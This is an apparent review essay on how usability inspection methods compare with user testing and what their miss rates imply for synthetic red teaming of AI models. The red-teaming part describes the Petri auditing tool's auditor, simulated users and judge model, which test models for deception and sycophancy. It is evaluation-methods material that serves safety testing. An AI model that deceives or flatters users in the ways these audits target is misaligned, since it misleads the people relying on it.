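# What usability inspection without real users misses, and what that implies for synthetic red teaming of AI

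## Usability inspection and synthetic red teaming: how each works

Usability inspection means examining a software interface, without users, to predict the problems that users would have with it. Interface design specialists have practised it systematically since about 1990. Synthetic red teaming is a much newer practice in which language models take the place of the people who would talk to an AI system or try to abuse it, so that developers can find harmful behaviour before others encounter it. Both practices raise the question of whether an inspector or a language model can foresee what will go wrong for real users.

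Usability researchers have compared the problems inspectors predict with the problems real users have with the same interfaces. Understanding the results requires some knowledge of what inspectors and testers do.

### Usability problems and user tests

The International Organization for Standardization's 1998 definition, cited in *Shaking the usability tree*, ties a product's usability to specified users pursuing specified goals in a specified context. A usability problem is likewise a system feature that makes it hard for some user to reach a goal in a given situation. It need not affect every user, since a label that stops a newcomer may never trouble a clerk who has clicked it for years. Nielsen and Molich (1990), in *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces*, counted a design feature as a problem if one could expect it to bother some users during some reasonable use. Whether to repair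 it is a later decision that depends on how many people it affects and whether the repair would slow down everyone else.

User tests find such problems directly, by having people from the intended audience try real tasks while an observer records their difficulties. Lewis and Rieman (1993), in *Task-Centered User Interface Design*, recommend recruiting people who resemble the eventual users, such as doctors for a medical system, or medical students if doctors are unavailable. The tasks should also resemble real work. Lewis and Rieman mention a telephone banking service whose testers had tried each function separately, such as checking a balance or transferring money. The testers had never tried checking the balance and then deciding on a transfer, and there were big problems with that combination.

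The system does not have to be complete. A tester can lay a drawing of a screen on the table, ask what the user would press, and bring out the next drawing. A hidden person can also stand in for missing software. John Gould at IBM tested a speech transcription system before its speech recognition was ready, while a fast typist did the transcribing.

Users think aloud as they work, saying what they are trying to do and what puzzles them. The observer may say "keep talking" but should not explain anything or ask pointed questions, because a single word about a feature can draw the user's attention to it, and people asked for a reason will invent one for almost anything. Afterwards the observer lists every difficulty and, where the record allows, its likely cause. In one test of a menu-driven system for law offices, users read "parameter" as "perimeter". The designers had used the word throughout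 the documentation without realizing it was jargon.

### Heuristic evaluation

Inspectors try to reach a similar list of difficulties by examining the interface themselves. In heuristic evaluation, they check it against a short list of design principles, or heuristics. Long lists existed already. The guideline collections of the 1980s ran to about a thousand rules, which developers found intimidating, and Rolf Molich and Jakob Nielsen cut them down to nine. Four of the nine will do here:

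- Speak the user's language: choose words that users know, and avoid system jargon.
- Provide feedback: let users see what the system is doing and what state it is in.
- Write good error messages: friendly, precise and constructive.
- Prevent errors: keep users from starting a wrong action at all.

Nielsen's *How to Conduct a Heuristic Evaluation* recommends three to five evaluators. Each works alone for an hour or two and goes through the interface at least twice, once to get a feel for the flow and once to examine individual elements. The evaluators list each problem separately and name the principle it violates; they can't list something just because they dislike it. They talk to each other and merge their lists only after everyone has finished, so that no one's findings influence anyone else's. They may then rate how serious each problem is. An evaluator who does not understand the subject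 matter can ask about it and get an answer, which a user in a test normally cannot.

### Cognitive walkthrough

A cognitive walkthrough always follows a task, whereas heuristic evaluation can go screen by screen without one. The analyst works through the task action by action, asking at each step whether a user would know what to do. *Usability Evaluation with the Cognitive Walkthrough* (Rieman, Franzke and Redmiles, 1995) summarises the psychological theory behind the method, which describes how people learn an unfamiliar system by exploring it. A user sets a goal, searches the interface for available actions, picks the one that seems to lead towards the goal, and then checks the system's response for signs of progress.

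Before starting, the analyst needs a description of the users and what they know, a task, a fairly detailed design, and a complete list of the correct actions. Lewis and Rieman, who helped to develop the method, warn that beginners often skip the list of actions. They stumble through the interface in search of the right sequence and then evaluate their own stumbling. With the list in hand, the analyst puts four questions to every action on it:

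1. Will the user want the effect that this action has?
2. Will the user notice the control for it?
3. Will the user recognise that this control produces that effect?
4. Once the action is done, will the response show the user that the task is moving forward?

The analyst must back each yes answer with a believable success story about the user and each no answer with a believable failure story (Jacobsen and John, 1999, *A Tale of Two Critics*), which marks a usability problem.

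Lewis and Rieman try this on a desktop photocopier with its power button on the back. The user's task is to copy one page, and the first correct action is to switch the machine on. The obvious story, that she presses the button because she knows a copier needs power, fails because office copiers are usually on already, this one has no light to show that it is off, and she cannot see the button without getting up from her chair. The analyst notes the problem, pretends someone has fixed it, and moves on to the next action.

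Part of that failure story depended on knowing that the copier stands on a desk and that the user is sitting at it. Lewis and Rieman think no written specification could include all such details, and they expect the best walkthroughs from designers who have worked closely with real users. So even though a walkthrough doesn't involve users, it draws on what someone learned from working with them earlier.

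### One error message, inspected twice

Lauesen and Musgrove (2005), in *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces versus Usability Testing*, give an example from an old version of Microsoft Word. A user wants half a line of empty space after the text and types "0.5 lines" into the spacing field. Word rejects the entry as invalid because the user should have typed "0.5 li". Neither the error message nor its Help button helps the user correct the entry.

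Lauesen and Musgrove go through all nine heuristics. The dialogue breaks the rule about using the user's language, since the user writes "lines" and the program requires "li". The error message is unfriendly, does not identify the faulty field and gives no usable advice. A menu of units would have prevented the mistake. Feedback is fine, because the spacing on the page changes visibly once the entry is right. The evaluator can also ask what the labels "Before" and "After" refer to, or whether a user would miss an OK button in the help box. These points vary greatly in importance, and Lauesen and Musgrove remark that an evaluator who treated every detail of an interface this way would overwhelm the designer. Lauesen would rather add a tenth rule, to explain by example, and have the error message show a few acceptable entries.

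A walkthrough of the same task would begin from the correct actions: open the dialogue, click in the "After" field, type "0.5 li", confirm. It would predict failure at the typing step. The user wants the extra space and can see the field, but someone who thinks in ordinary English has no reason to write "li" instead of "lines". That failure story identifies the cause precisely but leaves out the error message, which appears only after the user has left the correct path. Jacobsen and John pass on a suggestion from an earlier case study that analysts also walk through the task of recovering from a mistake, which would cover the error message.

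Every inspection method produces a list of problems that the evaluator believes may happen. Lauesen and Musgrove contrast these with problems found in a user test, which have happened to at least one person. The two lists may differ because inspectors suspect some problems that never occur and miss others. For example, a user might type something into the spacing field that no inspector had thought of.

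### Why inspection spread

For most companies, the alternative to inspection was no usability evaluation at all. Nielsen and Molich cite a 1989 survey of Danish companies with software projects in which 6 percent used the thinking-aloud method and none used any other kind of test with users. Firms lacked the time, expertise or inclination to test with users, or had never done it.

A method that people could learn in half a day was therefore attractive. In *A Heuristic Evaluation of a World Wide Web Prototype*, Levi and Conrad describe how the US Bureau of Labor Statistics came to use heuristic evaluation in the mid-1990s. The bureau had a prototype website of about a hundred pages and little time or money to evaluate it. The evaluation took each evaluator about four hours, and each group of four finished in two days. The interface experts among the evaluators were still adamant that such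 evaluations should not replace tests with users.

Timing mattered as much as money, because an inspector can work from a sketch. Rieman and colleagues note that user tests needed at least a working prototype, so they traditionally came at the end of the design cycle, when changes were so expensive that developers often ignored the recommendations.

Inspection has advantages besides saving effort. Lewis and Rieman point out that thousands of people may use a popular program, each with slightly different problems, while a few dozen may test it. A test cannot reveal a difficulty that none of its participants has, but an analyst can imagine whole classes of users. According to Lauesen and Musgrove, an evaluator can also keep working for several hours, while a test user tires after about one and may have seen only a few screens by then.

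Inspection may save less time than its reputation suggests. Lauesen and Musgrove calculated the staff time for a small early evaluation using each method. A test with three users came to 11 hours, and a heuristic evaluation by two people came to 11.5, including the time a developer spends listening to the findings. These figures exclude the time for recruiting users or evaluators and for filling a mock-up with realistic data.

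### Red teaming, with models in place of people

Red teaming means deliberately probing an AI system to bring out harmful behaviour before others encounter it. Microsoft distinguishes it from benchmarking, in which developers score a model on a standard set of questions. Red teamers probe the whole product, since some risks arise only when a model, its users and outside systems interact. In synthetic red teaming, language models do some or all of the probing.

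Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025, is a convenient example. Anthropic has used it in the alignment assessment of each of its Claude models since Claude Sonnet 4.5. This assessment checks for tendencies such as deception before release. Researchers automate this testing for reasons similar to those for usability inspection. Anthropic says that without such a tool, researchers have to build test environments, run the models, read the transcripts and add up the results by hand.

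Any test of this kind starts from a threat model, meaning the harms, users, attackers and settings it is meant to cover. Petri's users express theirs in seed instructions, short texts that each specify a type of audit. The current version comes with more than 170 of these, according to its documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, and users can also write their own.

A language model called the auditor then turns the seed instruction into a conversation. It may act as an attacker or as a simulated user, which is a language model instructed to play a person talking to the system under test. Petri's auditor also simulates the task and the full environment, including the software tools that appear to be available to the tested model and the results those tools return (*Audit tools of the trade*, 2026). If an approach fails, the auditor can normally roll the conversation back and try another.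 *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) switched this ability off to simplify measurement and limited the auditor to 30 turns per audit.

In synthetic red teaming, the target is the model under test. The red teamer runs it and sees its real replies, even though the situation is artificial. This gives the red teamer more evidence of the system's behaviour than a usability inspector has when working from a paper sketch, since the inspector has to imagine what both the system and the user would do.

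The last component is the judge model, a language model that decides whether a response counts as harmful or a task as done. Petri's judge scores the finished transcript against a fixed set of criteria. Researchers first built Petri to find situations in which a model misbehaves at all. According to *Audit tools of the trade*, others have since extended it to estimate how often the misbehaviour occurs. This use is more demanding because a frequency measured in staged conversations applies to real ones only if the two are similar in the ways that affect how often the model misbehaves.

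### Harm that an attacker seeks and harm that befalls an ordinary user

Anthropic's examples of what Petri checks for include sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and cooperation with harmful requests. Someone who asks for help with a crime wants the harmful answer and will rephrase the request until it works. But a person who wants honest advice on a bad plan and gets flattery instead may never learn that anything went wrong.

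Conversations on the same subject can involve different kinds of harm. Suppose two people ask a chatbot how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. One intends to poison a relative, so the harm is attacker-sought. The other is a parent who has misremembered a child's weight, doesn't mention a second medicine, and reads a cautious answer as permission. That harm arises in ordinary use, partly from the answer and partly from what the parent typed, omitted and misunderstood.

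This changes which parts of a simulation must be realistic. If a model-written prompt gets dangerous instructions out of the target, a human attacker can send the same prompt, so it hardly matters whether a person would have thought of it. A simulated parent, however, is useful only if it makes the mistakes that parents make, and simulated users behave differently from people. A developer who relies on one needs to know how real users behave, much as the analyst at the photocopier had to know that the user was sitting down.

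## How predicted problems are scored against what users experience

Researchers check an inspection by comparing the problems that inspectors predicted with the problems that users had. A predicted problem that users had is a hit, and one that they did not have is a false alarm. A problem that users had but no inspector predicted is a miss.

Three scores follow from these counts. Cockton and Woolrych (2002), in *Sale Must End*, take them from a 1997 article by Andrew Sears:

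- Thoroughness = hits ÷ (hits + misses). This is the share of the known real problems that the inspectors predicted.
- Validity = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms). This is the share of the inspectors' predictions that were right.
- Effectiveness = thoroughness × validity.

All three scores run from 0 to 1. Andre (2000), in *Determining the Effectiveness of the Usability Problem Inspector*, notes that thoroughness and validity correspond to recall and precision, which information scientists use to judge document searches. Neither is enough alone. An inspector who reported every button and label as a problem would miss very little, but most of the reports would be false alarms. An inspector who reported only one obvious, real problem would have perfect validity but miss all the others. Multiplying the two scores gives a low result in both cases.

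### A worked example

Suppose tests with users reveal 40 problems in a theatre's booking website. Inspectors have predicted 50 problems, and 20 of these match problems found in the tests. The researchers then run more tests, which reveal another 20 problems, 5 of which the inspectors had predicted.

| | First tests | After more tests |
|---|---|---|
| Known real problems | 40 | 60 |
| Predictions | 50 | 50 |
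| Hits | 20 | 25 |
| Misses | 20 | 35 |
| False alarms | 30 | 25 |
| Thoroughness | 20/40 = 0.50 | 25/60 = 0.42 |
| Validity | 20/50 = 0.40 | 25/50 = 0.50 |
| Effectiveness | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The inspectors' predictions are the same in both columns. Validity rose because five apparent false alarms became hits. Thoroughness fell because the inspectors had predicted only a quarter of the new problems, compared with half of the original ones. Effectiveness, which combines the two, hardly changed.

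Effectiveness also treats the two kinds of error as equally serious. An inspection with a thoroughness of 0.80 and a validity of 0.25 would score 0.20, the same as the first column, but the theatre might much prefer it. Cockton and Woolrych say that misses can be fatal in online shopping, whereas people who have already bought a program will mostly struggle on with it.

None of the three scores distinguishes trivial problems from serious ones. Andre suggests calculating thoroughness separately for each severity level. If 10 of the original 40 problems stop people from buying a ticket and the inspectors predicted 3 of those, their thoroughness for serious problems is 0.30, no matter how many cosmetic problems they predicted.

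### How complete the list of real problems is

The example shows that all three scores depend on how much testing the researchers have done. Andre gives a formula for the average share of problems a test reveals. If every user has the same probability p of running into any given problem, n users reveal 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ of the problems. If p is 0.30, five users reveal about 83 percent. James R. Lewis found that p was only 0.16 in office software, which means five users reveal about 58 percent.

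Test results also depend on which users take part. Cockton and Woolrych examined a test with 12 people and concluded that different random groups of six would have given very different pictures of which problems existed and how serious they were.

One remedy is asymptotic testing, in which researchers keep adding users until new problems stop appearing. *Falsification testing for usability inspection method assessment* (Woolrych, Cockton and Hindmarch, 2004) recommends it for measuring thoroughness and credits it to *Criteria For Evaluating Usability Evaluation Methods* (Hartson, Andre and Williges, 2003). To measure validity, the 2004 paper uses falsification testing, which gives users tasks chosen to bring out each predicted problem.

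Researchers want to know what problems people would have in their own work, and even a very long series of tests measures this only indirectly. Andre compares this to buying military aircraft. Commanders want aircraft that win battles, but they cannot stage a battle to test them, so they specify an altitude, a speed and an accuracy and hope that these predict success. A usability laboratory is a similar substitute because the developers choose the tasks and the surroundings. Woolrych and colleagues list other ways to find real problems, including help-desk logs, users' diaries and observation of people at work.

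Some researchers have scored predictions without user tests. One approach is to plant known faults in a system and count how many the inspectors find, but the result then depends on how well the researchers invent realistic faults. Another is to ask experts which predictions are real, but experts disagree. A third is to merge the lists from several inspection methods and treat the merged list as the truth. Andre shows that this third approach makes validity meaningless, because every prediction is on the merged list and so every inspection method has a validity of exactly 1. Pooling the findings of several automated red-teaming tools and treating the pool as the full list of harms would create the same problem.

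### From recordings and reports to counts

Researchers have to turn hours of recordings into a list of problems before they can count hits. A user who stops for ten seconds may be lost or may just be reading. *Ingredients and Meals Rather Than Recipes* (Woolrych, Hornbæk and colleagues, 2011) discusses two structured procedures for this work, SUPEX and DEVAN. Both produce different lists from the ones people make without a procedure, and researchers can set up either one to get different lists from the same recordings, depending on what interests them.

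The next step is to decide whether two reports describe the same problem. Suppose an inspector of the theatre website writes that the seat colours are unclear, and an observer in a user test writes that someone tried to book a seat that was already taken. The inspector's prediction counts as a hit if the user misread the colours, but matching the reports is wrong if the user never looked at them, because the two reports then have different causes. Andre notes that two observers often describe the same problem in very different words, and that researchers usually settle such cases by expert judgement, which varies widely.

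Looser matching between predicted and observed problems produces more hits. *Damaged Merchandise* (Gray and Salzman, 1998) describes a case study by John and Mashyna that matched individual problems strictly. A cognitive walkthrough predicted 18 problems that a user test could have revealed, and the user test revealed 37 that a walkthrough could have predicted. Only two problems were on both lists, which gives a thoroughness of 0.05 (2 of 37) and a validity of 0.11 (2 of 18). Sorting the problems into categories such as "menu problems" might have made the lists seem to agree much better. John objected to such sorting for that reason and because a developer needs to know which item in which menu is causing trouble.

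Published percentages also need care because they can be mislabeled. Andre's survey of earlier studies lists 5 percent as the validity of John and Mashyna's walkthrough, but by the formulas above, 5 percent is its thoroughness.

Finally, inspectors sometimes think of a problem, decide that it would not trouble anyone, and leave it out of their report. Woolrych and colleagues therefore distinguish five outcomes in their 2004 paper, and they trace how a researcher might mistake one for another:

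| Outcome | What the inspector did | What users experienced | How a researcher might miscount it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Reported the problem | Had it | As a false alarm, if the tests never exposed it or the researcher misread the recordings; as a miss, if the researcher merged the prediction with a different one |
| False alarm | Reported the problem | Did not have it | As a hit, if the researcher misread the recordings |
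| Miss | Never thought of it | Had it | As a hit, if the researcher misread the recordings |
| Wrongly dropped | Considered and rejected it | Had it | As a miss, if nobody recorded the decision; as rightly dropped, if the tests never exposed it or the researcher misread the recordings |
| Rightly dropped | Considered and rejected it | Did not have it | As wrongly dropped, if the researcher misread the recordings; not counted at all, if nobody recorded the decision |

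Wrongly dismissing a real problem lowers thoroughness just as missing it does. Inspectors need a better way to search the interface if they never thought of the problem, but a better understanding of what users can cope with if they dismissed it. To tell these cases apart, Woolrych and colleagues have inspectors fill in a longer report form that includes the problems they rejected.

### Gray and Salzman's critique

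Researchers in the early 1990s took few of these precautions. At a 1995 conference, Wayne Gray organised a panel on whether cheap usability methods were a discount or a disservice, and he attacked the studies that had compared those methods. The argument attracted enough interest that Gray and Marilyn Salzman wrote a full review. They picked five influential experiments from 1991 to 1993 and examined whether each one's design supported its claims.

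Gray and Salzman's most detailed example is an experiment by Robin Jeffries and three colleagues at Hewlett-Packard, who tried four ways of evaluating a visual interface to the Unix operating system. Four interface specialists each examined it alone. One team of three software engineers checked it against a long set of guidelines, and another team of three did a cognitive walkthrough. A usability expert tested it with six users. Jeffries and colleagues concluded that the specialists' reviews, which they called heuristic evaluation, had found the most problems at the lowest cost. Gray and Salzman found five kinds of flaws in the experiment.

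The groups were tiny. Two of them worked as teams, so Gray and Salzman count four independent results for the specialists and one for each of the other methods. One unusually good or bad evaluator, whom they call a wildcard, could have decided the outcome by chance, and Jeffries and colleagues ran no statistical tests that might have ruled this out.

An experiment by Desurvire, Kondziela and Atwood was even more vulnerable to this problem. They reported that specialists using one method named "almost twice as many" problems of certain kinds as specialists using another. For the most serious kind, the totals were five and three, from groups of three people. Desurvire and colleagues had defended such small groups by citing Nielsen's advice that three evaluators are enough for a heuristic evaluation. That advice is meant for companies looking for faults in their products. The studies behind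 it had used far more people, 34 in one case, because researchers comparing methods have to separate the effect of the method from that of the people using it.

The groups differed in more than method. The specialists at Hewlett-Packard were interface experts, while the two teams were programmers. Two of the three engineers who used guidelines had already spent 20 and 40 hours with the product, and nobody else had. The specialists worked at their own pace over two weeks, while the users had three hours of training and a two-hour test. Any of these differences could explain a difference in results.

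In the study by Jeffries and colleagues, the people who rated how serious the problems were read each one in the original words of whoever reported it. The researchers admitted that it was easy to tell which problems came from the user test and that this may have biased the ratings. They also did not match problems across methods, so nobody knows how much the four lists overlapped.

Gray and Salzman consider measurement the most important issue in the field. They say that in four of the five experiments, the experimenters counted every problem an evaluator named as a real one, and so scored false alarms as successes along with hits. In a 1992 experiment with 64 evaluators, Nielsen counted anything an evaluator named as a real problem, without a user test to check it. That experiment could show at most that experts name more potential problems than novices do.

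Each result came from one combination of people, product and setting, so it may not generalise to others. Method names could also mislead. The specialists in Jeffries and colleagues' experiment did not use a short list of principles, so they did not do a heuristic evaluation as the term was later used. Nielsen nevertheless cited the experiment as independent confirmation that heuristic evaluation is efficient.

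**Conclusions beyond the data.** Jeffries and colleagues advised that heuristic evaluation depends on having several experienced evaluators, but they had not varied the number of evaluators or their experience. Gray and Salzman accept that experts can give advice from their own experience, but object that readers could not tell it apart from advice based on the experiment.

The five experiments were flawed to different degrees. Gray and Salzman present the one by Karat, Campbell and Fiegel at IBM as a model for research inside a company. Karat and colleagues randomly assigned 48 people to conditions and tested two products. The experiment's main flaw was that its statistical analysis ignored differences between individuals, which a better analysis of the same data could have taken into account. Gray and Salzman think no conclusions about methods or expertise can safely be drawn from Desurvire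 and colleagues' experiment.

### The replies

Before publication, an anonymous reviewer objected that Gray and Salzman were treating every remark in a discussion section as a finding, when many were just advice to colleagues. Other people told them before publication that poor information was better than none. Gray and Salzman answered that, if they still had to tell companies what to change, they would trust their own judgement over data they knew to be bad.

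The journal *Human-Computer Interaction* then published 61 pages of commentary on the review and a rejoinder by Gray and Salzman, according to the bibliographic database dblp. One commentator, Mackay, had trained in experimental psychology and moved into industry, where laboratory experiments had rarely helped with the problems at hand. In *Triangulation within and across HCI disciplines*, Mackay expected some readers to dismiss the review as laboratory standards blindly applied to field studies, but commended it.

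Mackay puts less of the blame on the individual experiments. No single study can rule out every rival explanation, and other sciences cope with this because later researchers repeat or challenge earlier results. Researchers who studied how people use computers rarely did either. Mackay wanted them to repeat each other's work and to study the same question with different kinds of evidence.

One of Mackay's own experiments shows why. People learned a text editor in pairs while a hidden researcher sent them tips. Each tip suited what one person was doing at that moment, and the partner received the same tip at an effectively random time. Both learned the commands whether or not the tips were relevant, so a researcher who measured only learning would have concluded that timing did not matter. But all but one participant enjoyed the relevant tips and disliked the random ones.

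Mackay's remedy depends on better and more varied studies eventually showing which methods work best. Woolrych and colleagues, in *Ingredients and Meals Rather Than Recipes*, doubt that this is possible. All four had published comparisons of evaluation methods, and they came to think that such studies compare whole situations rather than methods alone. The published instructions for heuristic evaluation do not supply knowledge of the users, their tasks or the product, so evaluators have to bring that knowledge or get it from colleagues, much as a cook needs ingredients and skill as well as a recipe.

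There is good evidence that much of what an inspection finds depends on the evaluator rather than the method. When Jeffries and colleagues asked evaluators how they had found each problem, those using guidelines attributed 34 percent of problems to earlier experience with the system and 23 percent to side effects, such as noticing a badly organised menu while checking the layout. In their study of heuristic evaluation, Cockton and Woolrych judged that for 69 percent of predictions, evaluators had cited a principle that did not fit the problem.

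Small additions can also change the scores. In two later studies, student evaluators still used heuristic evaluation, but with the longer report form, which asked why they kept or rejected each problem. Validity rose from 31 percent to between 48 and 63 percent. Woolrych and colleagues infer that whenever one method has outperformed another, the result could plausibly have gone the other way in different circumstances.

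That is a strong argument against ranking methods, but a weaker one against measurement, since the evidence for the report form is itself a comparison of validity scores. That comparison is also between separate studies, which may have differed in more than the form. A company can still learn from testing its own evaluators, with their own materials, on its own kind of product, but it cannot assume that another company would get the same score from a method with the same name.

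### Which conclusions survive

The evidence does not support a general claim that heuristic evaluation is better than cognitive walkthrough, or the reverse, or any ranking based on how many problems each method named. Gray and Salzman accept a few narrower results. They find Nielsen and Phillips's experiment convincing evidence that inspectors are better at judging which of two interfaces will be faster to use than at estimating how long each will take. They consider the IBM experiment suggestive evidence that user tests do better than walkthroughs, though perhaps only under that experiment's conditions.

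Most of the critique concerns comparisons between methods. Checking whether inspectors overlook problems that users have is simpler. It requires one set of predictions, a careful record of what users did and a strict rule for matching the two, but not a fair comparison between methods.

User testing gives firmer evidence about misses than about false alarms. Testing too few users can make a correct prediction look like a false alarm, but it cannot make inspectors seem to have overlooked a problem they predicted. In the theatre example, further testing turned five false alarms into hits, and more might have converted others. No amount of testing could have removed any of the original 20 misses, because users had already had those problems and the inspectors had not predicted them. Researchers can still create a spurious miss by misreading a recording or carelessly merging two predictions,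 and thoroughness can rise or fall as new problems are found.

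## Problems that inspection misses

In studies that matched inspectors' predictions one by one with the problems users had, the inspectors missed anywhere from about a third of the problems to all of them. The studies differ in how many inspectors took part, how much they knew, whether they had a working product to try, and how strictly the researchers matched predictions to problems. The misses also have different causes, and hiring more inspectors can prevent only some of them.

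### Experiments from the early 1990s

*User Interface Evaluation in the Real World* (Jeffries, Miller and colleagues, 1991) compared four ways of finding problems in Hewlett-Packard's Unix interface. The four specialists who reviewed it found 105 separate problems, the guidelines and walkthrough teams found 35 each, and the user test found 31. Seven people then rated the severity of every problem, and 18 of the 31 from the user test fell in the most severe third, compared with 28 of the specialists' 105. Those ratings may be biased, and the experiment gives no miss rate because nobody matched the problems found by one method against those found by another.

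Jeffries and colleagues give one example of a problem that inspection would probably miss. In the pre-release version, anyone who deleted their home directory (the folder that holds a user's own files and settings) could not log in again, and one test user did this by accident. The researchers found it hard to imagine a guideline or walkthrough task that would reveal the fault, unless it had been written for exactly that fault and was therefore useless for other products. They say that the user test also missed many serious problems.

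The IBM experiment by Karat, Campbell and Fiegel gives a better idea of how much inspectors overlook. It compared user tests with walkthroughs of two office packages that combined text, spreadsheets and graphics. For each package, six people took part in user tests, six did a walkthrough alone, and six pairs did one together. Sessions lasted three hours, and everyone explored the package freely before working through nine scenarios. According to Gray and Salzman, the user tests revealed 21 significant problem areas that the walkthroughs missed, while the walkthroughs revealed only 3 that the user tests missed. About a third of the significant problems came up under all three conditions.

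The walkthrough groups had the same nine scenarios as the users, so a lack of suitable tasks cannot explain those 21 misses. But part of the difference may come from who was looking for problems, since usability specialists ran the user tests, while a mix of users, developers and specialists did the walkthroughs.

Desurvire, Kondziela and Atwood (1992), in *What is gained and lost when using methods other than empirical testing*, summarise the IBM result more dramatically, saying that laboratory tests found four and five times as many problems as inspection. Their own experiment is harder to interpret because the 18 users tried a prototype, while the inspectors, in groups of three, worked through six tasks with only paper flow charts. An inspector who missed a problem may have misjudged the users, or may just have needed a program that responds to a wrong click.

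### A walkthrough checked against eight users

Two studies document one failure of inspection in unusual detail. John and Mashyna began with a case study of one analyst's cognitive walkthrough. Jacobsen and John later added a second analyst and more users, and used both analysts' working diaries to trace the source of each missed problem.

The product was an authoring tool for science teaching. It resembled an advanced word processor and let teachers combine text, pictures, films and simulations into a document for students. Only a 44-page specification existed when the first analyst started work. He was a computer science researcher who had worked as a programmer and taken one course in cognitive psychology but none in interface design. After a half-hour lecture on evaluation methods, he chose the cognitive walkthrough and taught himself the method from published papers. He spent 45 hours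 in total, about half on the analysis.

Four people then tried a running version while thinking aloud. The analyst had missed about 90 percent of the 37 problems he could have predicted. He had predicted about 5 percent precisely and another 5 percent vaguely, pointing to the right part of the interface without saying what was wrong with it.

The second analyst managed computer facilities for a department and was studying software engineering part time. He had taken one course in interface design. He read only a practitioner's guide to the method, following the first analyst's advice to novices. He spent 32 hours on the evaluation and reported 7 problems, compared with the first analyst's 46.

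Jacobsen and John also tested four more users, because the tasks in the first test had not matched the analysts' tasks well enough. The eight users together had 103 problems. About half of these came from bugs, features that had changed since the specification, or details the specification left out, so it would be unfair to hold them against either analyst. Of the remaining 52, the first analyst missed 45 and the second missed all of them.

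Six of the first analyst's predictions matched problems that users had, three of them precisely, but none of these problems stopped anyone from finishing a task. One was a "go to page" command in a menu where users did not look for it. Developers could have fixed any of the six quickly at a late stage, so finding them early had little benefit.

### Where the two analysts went wrong

For each problem that an analyst missed, Jacobsen and John looked for the action at which he could have caught it. The same action often recurs within a task, so some problems appear more than once in their count.

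| Why the analyst missed the problem | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| His tasks did not cover that feature | 18% | 45% |
| He left the walkthrough of that action incomplete | 22% | 13% |
| He reported a different problem with the same action | 29% | 4% |
| He judged that users would manage | 19% | 9% |
| The problem was too general to belong to one action | 6% | 19% |
| He listed a wrong action, left one out or overlooked another route | 6% | 9% |

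The second analyst's biggest problem was his choice of tasks. He took eleven small tasks, such as locking a frame, from the headings of the specification. Jacobsen and John counted 74 things a user could do with the tool, and his tasks covered 17 of them. The first analyst instead rebuilt parts of a real teaching document, which covered 41.

Better tasks gave the first analyst more opportunities to find problems, but he missed most of them. About three quarters of the problems he missed occurred at actions on his list. Fatigue was probably part of the cause, since he left 11 percent of the actions blank in the first third of his action sequences and 63 percent in the last third.

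Both analysts also tended to stop at one problem per action. The first complained that nobody would look under the "Edit" menu for the command to add a page. A test user found it there but was annoyed that it had no keyboard shortcut. The analyst had written a failure story about the right menu item, but it described the wrong problem.

Judgements about what users would know were no more dependable. The two analysts disagreed over whether someone who wanted to add a glossary entry would recognise a button labelled "Gloss". Each had described the imagined user only briefly, roughly as a teacher who knew the Macintosh. Jacobsen and John suspect that each analyst filled in the rest from his own experience. If so, each walkthrough resembled a user test whose only participant was also the evaluator.

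Two novices are far too few to show how well cognitive walkthroughs usually work, and the 90 percent figure depends on only four users. The analysts also worked from a document while the users had software, and strict matching kept the number of hits low. But the situation was realistic in that, according to Jacobsen and John, developers commonly pick a method, read something about it and apply it themselves. The case is good evidence that a conscientious person can do this and miss nearly all the problems.

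### Reviews of working systems

Inspectors do better with a working system and some training, but they still miss many problems. In *Complementarity and Convergence of Heuristic Evaluation and Usability Test*, Law and Hvannberg studied a prototype website for exchanging teaching material between universities. Two evaluators inspected it, and ten people in Iceland and Switzerland each tried twelve tasks. The evaluators had missed 20 of the 39 problems the users had, a thoroughness of 0.49.

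Serious problems were not much easier to predict. The evaluators missed 15 of the 31 problems that Law and Hvannberg classed as major and 5 of the 8 classed as minor. These two evaluators may also have had an advantage. One had tested the functions of an earlier version three weeks before, and both later ran the user tests, where they could have been quicker to notice difficulties they had already predicted.

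Maguire and Isherwood (2019), in *A Comparison of User Testing and Heuristic Evaluation methods for identifying*, used larger groups. Sixteen regular computer users tried set tasks on a shopping site and a flight-booking site. Another sixteen people, all with some knowledge of usability or interface design, reviewed the same sites using Nielsen's ten heuristics. The reviewers reported 166 distinct problems, and the users encountered 36. Of all the problems, 81 percent came only from reviewers, 10 percent only from users, and 9 percent from both.

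The 10 percent is a share of a total made up mostly of reviewers' predictions, so it understates the proportion of users' problems that reviewers missed. The counts and percentages imply that reviewers predicted about 17 of the users' 36 problems and missed about 19. Thoroughness was therefore about 0.47, close to Law and Hvannberg's figure even though there were eight times as many inspectors.

Maguire and Isherwood asked the users to complete tasks but let the reviewers explore freely, which makes it harder to explain why the reviewers missed problems. A reviewer who never tried to book a flight could easily have missed a problem that appears halfway through a booking. Giving the reviewers the same tasks might have helped them find some of the problems they missed.

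### Seventeen teams and one hotel website

The strongest evidence in favour of inspection comes from the CUE-4 experiment. For a workshop in 2003, Rolf Molich and Robin Jeffries persuaded 17 leading usability teams to evaluate the online booking site of the Hotel Pennsylvania in New York. Eight teams reviewed the site as experts and nine tested it with users. Each team could report up to 50 problems.

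The organisers never determined whether one approach had found more problems than the other. Lauesen and Musgrove did, after Musgrove reduced about 600 reports to 145 distinct problems. User tests revealed 111 of these. The review teams together reported 72 of the 111 and missed 39 (35 percent), for a thoroughness of 0.65.

User-test teams also missed much of what other user-test teams found, so the reviewers' misses don't necessarily show that reviewers have a blind spot. Of the 39 problems, 24 appeared in only one user-test team's report, which means that eight of the nine teams that watched real users missed each of them.

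Lauesen and Musgrove therefore asked what the counts would look like if both kinds of team were equally likely to report any given problem. Suppose that exactly two of the 17 teams reported a problem. The probability that both were user-test teams is 9/17 × 8/16, or about 26 percent. There were 19 problems that exactly two teams reported, so one would expect about five of them to be missing from every expert review by chance alone. The same calculation for the other problems gives the last column of this table:

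| User-test teams that reported the problem | Problems that no review team reported | Number expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 28.6 |
| 2 | 7 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 7 | 2.2 |
| 4 or more | 1 | 0.7 |
| Total | 39 | 36.6 |

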